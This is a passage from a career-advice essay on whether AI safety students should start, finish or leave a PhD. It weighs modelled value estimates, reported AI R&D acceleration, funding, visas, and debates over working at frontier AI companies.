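The model also leaves out a better option, applying for jobs while still enrolled and leaving only with an offer. If delay carries no penalty, a job now is worth 10 units and finishing the doctorate is worth 7.3. Ana has a 60% chance of an offer and would otherwise finish as planned, so applying now is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7.3, or 8.9. That figure is a bit high, because if nobody hires Ana this year, she is probably a weaker candidate than the one in the model. But even if her later chance of a job fell from 70% to 50%, the total would be 8.1. Applying takes a few weeks, so there is rarely a good reason to leave before applying.

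The time left on the degree matters a great deal. The table, based on the same guesses, shows how much value work would have to lose each year for leaving without an offer to be better than finishing.

| Time left | If doctoral years are worth nothing | If they are worth 0.3 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 51% |
| 18 months | 23% | 39% |
| 2 years | 15% | 29% |
| 3 years | 4% | 17% |
| 4 years | Leaving wins even at 0% | 9% |

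### How fast research loses its value

The best recent evidence on the pace of AI comes from METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

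The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Suppose Ana used to assume that safety research loses 8% of its value a year. If progress has doubled, two years' worth of loss now happens every year, so she should use about 15%, the rate above which she should leave. METR's range runs from 1.1 times the old pace, where she should use 9% and finish, to 2.9 times, where she should use 21% and leave. The range doesn't settle the decision for someone in her position, but it should worry anyone with four years left.

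This conversion assumes that safety research loses value at the rate models improve on well-defined tasks, which may be wrong. Researchers have no answer key to check against when they decide what to test or whether a reassuring result is real, and Lorica notes that it's unclear how far the findings apply to messier work.

Much more alarmingly, Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. If Mowshowitz's extrapolation is right, it makes more sense for students to do whatever helps most in the next twelve months than to plan for ten years of useful work. Mowshowitz notes that the extrapolation could fail, for example if the estimates are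 wrong or the companies decide to stop.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* argues, by contrast, that forecasts shouldn't influence the decision much. It says that how well a person suits a particular doctorate probably matters more than when advanced AI arrives, because some jobs do far more good than others and people vary widely in how well they fit them. It also says that doctoral students can do useful work and can drop out fairly easily if the outlook changes. The guide was written when transformative AI by the end of the 2030s was considered only "plausible", so it assumed slower progress than METR does.

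Part of the argument still holds, because a median forecast leaves room for earlier and later dates, and the slow scenarios contain many more years of useful work than the fast ones. Suppose Ana thinks work is equally likely to lose none of its value each year or 30% of it. Leaving then averages 4.0 units and finishing averages 4.3. If she had used the midpoint, 15%, the two options would have tied.

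Fit can also outweigh speed, but the improvement has to be larger. If Ana were certain of the 30% loss, finishing would be the better choice only if it raised her later work above 1.8 units a year, rather than above 1.3. That could be true of someone who would make an excellent research lead and a mediocre engineer, but it seems unlikely for most students.

A cruder version of the timing argument favours a job over a PhD only because the job's useful years come sooner. Jad Tarifi, who used to lead an AI team at Google, says people who start a PhD now are throwing away years because AI will catch up before they graduate, according to Fore (2026), in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste of time*. But an AI that can replace a new PhD graduate can presumably replace a junior company researcher too.

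### An applicant with no offer elsewhere

Without a doctorate, someone with no other offer faces another year of applications, perhaps with some unpaid research in the evenings. A funded place with a decent supervisor is usually better, and the student can keep applying for jobs after starting. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* stresses that starting a PhD doesn't commit anyone to six years. It also warns that dropping out can upset a supervisor and harm the wider safety community, presumably by making professors warier of applicants who mention AI risk.

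The first thing to consider is funding. The same post tells readers not to do a PhD without it, and even a funded place can lose its funding. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports that the US government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion of research grants in early 2025, affecting about 3,800 projects. An applicant should ask how many years of the stipend the university itself guarantees, and what happens if the supervisor loses their grant.

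The applicant also needs to know whether the thesis can be on safety, and when that will be decided. Many American computer science programmes let students choose a supervisor after they arrive, so applicants may want to talk to two or three possible supervisors before accepting. In Britain, a place funded by one professor's grant often has a set topic.

80,000 Hours suggests that admission to a top-20 machine learning PhD programme requires something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference, and that some people need a year or two as a research assistant to get there. If work loses even 10% of its value with each year of delay, work started after two years of preparation and five of study is worth less than half as much as work started now. Someone that far from a good programme should probably put the time into a public project and applications for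 mentorship programmes, which could lead to either a job or a PhD.

### An applicant with a job or a fellowship

A permanent job offer changes the calculation more than any forecast does, because the chance of getting the job is now 100%. Suppose the alternative is a new five-year doctorate on safety. Even if work done later is worth as much as work done now, the job is worth 10 units, while the doctorate is worth 1.5 for the research done during it and about 4.6 for the five years afterwards. To match the job, the doctorate would have to make the person's later work almost two and a half times as valuable.

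The main exception is a job that teaches very little. For someone who wants to lead research, a doctorate with an excellent supervisor might be better than a job that only involves maintaining software. Applicants can judge this by asking who would mentor them and whether people previously hired into the role now choose any of their own projects.

*Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)*, written by an Oxford doctoral student who works on computer vision, estimates that three or four years as a research engineer are often more relevant than a four-year PhD in areas that depend on large models and datasets. The author also recommends one to three years in industry before deciding. He makes an exception for theory and evaluation, which need long concentration more than huge computers. A good deal of safety research is in those two areas.

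A fellowship is a weaker reason to turn down a doctorate, since it lasts about four months and most fellows don't get a permanent job from it. Applicants can often do both, because a fellowship that runs from May to August ends before most doctorates start, and some universities let students defer for a year. If the dates overlap and the university won't allow a deferral, the decision depends on how rare the doctoral offer is. An applicant who has an offer to work with an excellent supervisor, and may not get another, should be reluctant to give it up for a fellowship they could apply for again.

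International applicants should check the visa rules before comparing anything else, since a fellowship may not sponsor them.

### A second-year student

A 60% chance of a safety job is far too optimistic for most people with one paper and no reference that a safety team trusts. At that chance, the model makes leaving look attractive for a second-year student, who usually has three or four years left. If the chance is 30%, leaving is worth 3.0 units and finishing in three years is worth 6.4, assuming work loses no value with delay. Even if work loses 30% of its value each year, the two options are about equal. The student can find out whether 60% or 30% is closer by applying for safety jobs.

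People at the companies tend to encourage students to leave. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, advises promising students to join AI labs before they finish their degrees, and says people who did so have performed exceptionally well, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. Labs wanted these people enough to hire them early, so their success is weak evidence of how an average student would do after quitting and then looking for a job. Brown's employer also benefits when good students leave. Students with a strong offer have a decent reason to follow his advice, but it is a poor reason to drop out without one.

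A leave of absence lets a student try a job or fellowship and come back. Before asking for one, the student should find out whether the university allows leave for paid work, how long it can last and whether the funding will still be there afterwards. In the United States, a student visa normally depends on being enrolled, so an international student who takes leave can lose the right to stay in the country. If leave isn't possible, an internship that counts towards the degree may be. International students should talk to the university's international office before accepting an offer.

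Changing the thesis topic can be worth as much as changing jobs. For a student with three years left, moving from an irrelevant topic to a useful safety topic raises the annual loss at which leaving becomes the better choice from 4% to 17%. A student whose grant fixes the topic can try to switch supervisors, which is awkward but much less drastic than leaving.

### A student within 18 months of finishing

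With 18 months left, finishing comes out ahead in the model unless work loses more than about 23% of its value a year. But the model overstates the benefit of finishing, because a student this far along already has most of the training. Suppose Ana would do 1.2 units of work a year if she left today and 1.3 if she finished. If her work loses no value from delay, leaving is worth 7.2 units and finishing 7.7. Most of that small advantage comes from the degree itself, so it matters whether any employer she wants to work for cares about it.

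A student partway through a doctorate should first work out how much work is left. Someone with three published papers on related subjects may be able to turn them into a thesis in a few months, while someone who still needs a major experiment could easily take two years. Students who are close to finishing should ask the employer to wait. Companies often recruit doctoral students well before they graduate, so the request is normal and unlikely to lead to anything worse than a refusal.

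If the employer won't wait, a student may be able to write up while working, which some universities allow. But a demanding job may leave no time for the thesis, and a nearly finished doctorate counts for nothing in a faculty application. It would be sensible to agree a submission date and some protected writing time before starting the job.

International students in the US have an extra reason to finish. The rules there have long let people with a new technical degree work for up to three years before an employer has to sponsor a visa, and students who leave without a degree can lose that option. Some students can leave with a master's degree that also qualifies, and the rules change, so this is worth checking early.

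### Whether a company job should be the goal

Some people who know the companies' safety teams well no longer believe that a year on one is a year of useful work, which is an assumption behind the calculations so far.

People had left AI companies with warnings before the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, but this time key staff who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit soon afterwards and argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

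Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, then asked others to follow them. In his open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He thinks neither the companies nor the governments involved are ready to build such systems safely.

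Bengio also writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. A new researcher earning $350,000 a year has the same temptation, and a financial reason to give in to it. But Bengio has an interest here too, because he is recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. He says the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

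He concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than anyone outside, which is the strongest argument for staying. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research needs, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped. They worry that less conscientious people will replace them if they quit, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. Benton left for METR because he thinks companies will underinvest in safety until outsiders can see what they are doing.

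The worry about replacements is reasonable for a senior researcher who can delay a release. It applies much less to a newcomer, because the companies turn away many able applicants who care about safety, and the next person on the list would probably do similar work. A newcomer who joins also does less harm than Bengio implies in his letter, because the company would have filled the job anyway.

Leaving an AI company can also draw public attention to AI risk. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in attention in the days after Coxon's post, helped by company chief executives who were calling for a slowdown themselves. People listened to Coxon partly because he had worked at Anthropic, so even this argument for leaving depends on somebody having joined.

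Well-informed people have moved in both directions. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a large funder to help design Claude's character. He had spent almost seven years at the funder studying risks such as AI systems that seek power. Less than a year later, Benton moved in the opposite direction.

The dispute is about whether safety teams change what their companies do, and an applicant can ask about that. An interviewer should be able to describe a time when the team's findings delayed or altered a release, even if the details are confidential. The choice also depends on what the applicant wants to study, since they need to be inside a company to monitor unreleased models but not to spend the next three years experimenting on open ones. Anyone who joins could write down beforehand what would make them leave, since it will be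 harder to think clearly about it once they have colleagues they like and unvested shares.

### Where else a doctorate leads

The calculation changes for students who decide not to work at the companies, because a faculty job requires a PhD. Professors can choose their own questions, criticise the companies freely and train other safety researchers, so one good appointment might be worth much more than 1.3 units a year.

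New AI PhDs are now less likely to go into academia. In 2011, 41% went to industry and 42% to academia. By 2022 the figures were 71% and 20%, according to Stanford data quoted by 爱范儿. The same article cites a study of about 42,000 American AI researchers, which found that roughly 70% of those who left universities for companies were still at a company five years later. Many of them surely preferred it there, since the top 1% of company researchers earn $1.94 million a year and their university counterparts $392,000. Still, students who plan to work at a company and later return to academia are taking a risk, because most people who leave don't come back.

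Academic jobs in the United States may also be getting less attractive. Azoulay and colleagues surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine after the 2025 funding cuts. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from how they had felt six months earlier. Biomedical research depends heavily on government grants, so computer scientists may be less affected. If many candidates for academic jobs leave, those who stay could find it easier to get a post, provided universities can still afford to hire.

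Government is another possibility. *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)* lists some national laboratories among the few employers that explicitly require a doctorate. People who want to do technical work on frontier systems without joining the companies that build them could consider the UK's AI Security Institute, which assesses the risks of advanced models.

Nonprofits mostly look for the same things as the companies' safety teams, so a doctorate helps there mainly as training. Theory is a partial exception, because 80,000 Hours says that a PhD in maths or theoretical computer science is fairly common among theoretical researchers in industry, though not always necessary. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, was willing to hire people with no research background. It looked for original ideas about open problems, experience of designing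 algorithms or proving theorems, and evidence of careful thought about alignment. A maths student could work on one of those problems for a few weeks before applying anywhere, which would give them some idea of whether they want to spend five years on such questions.
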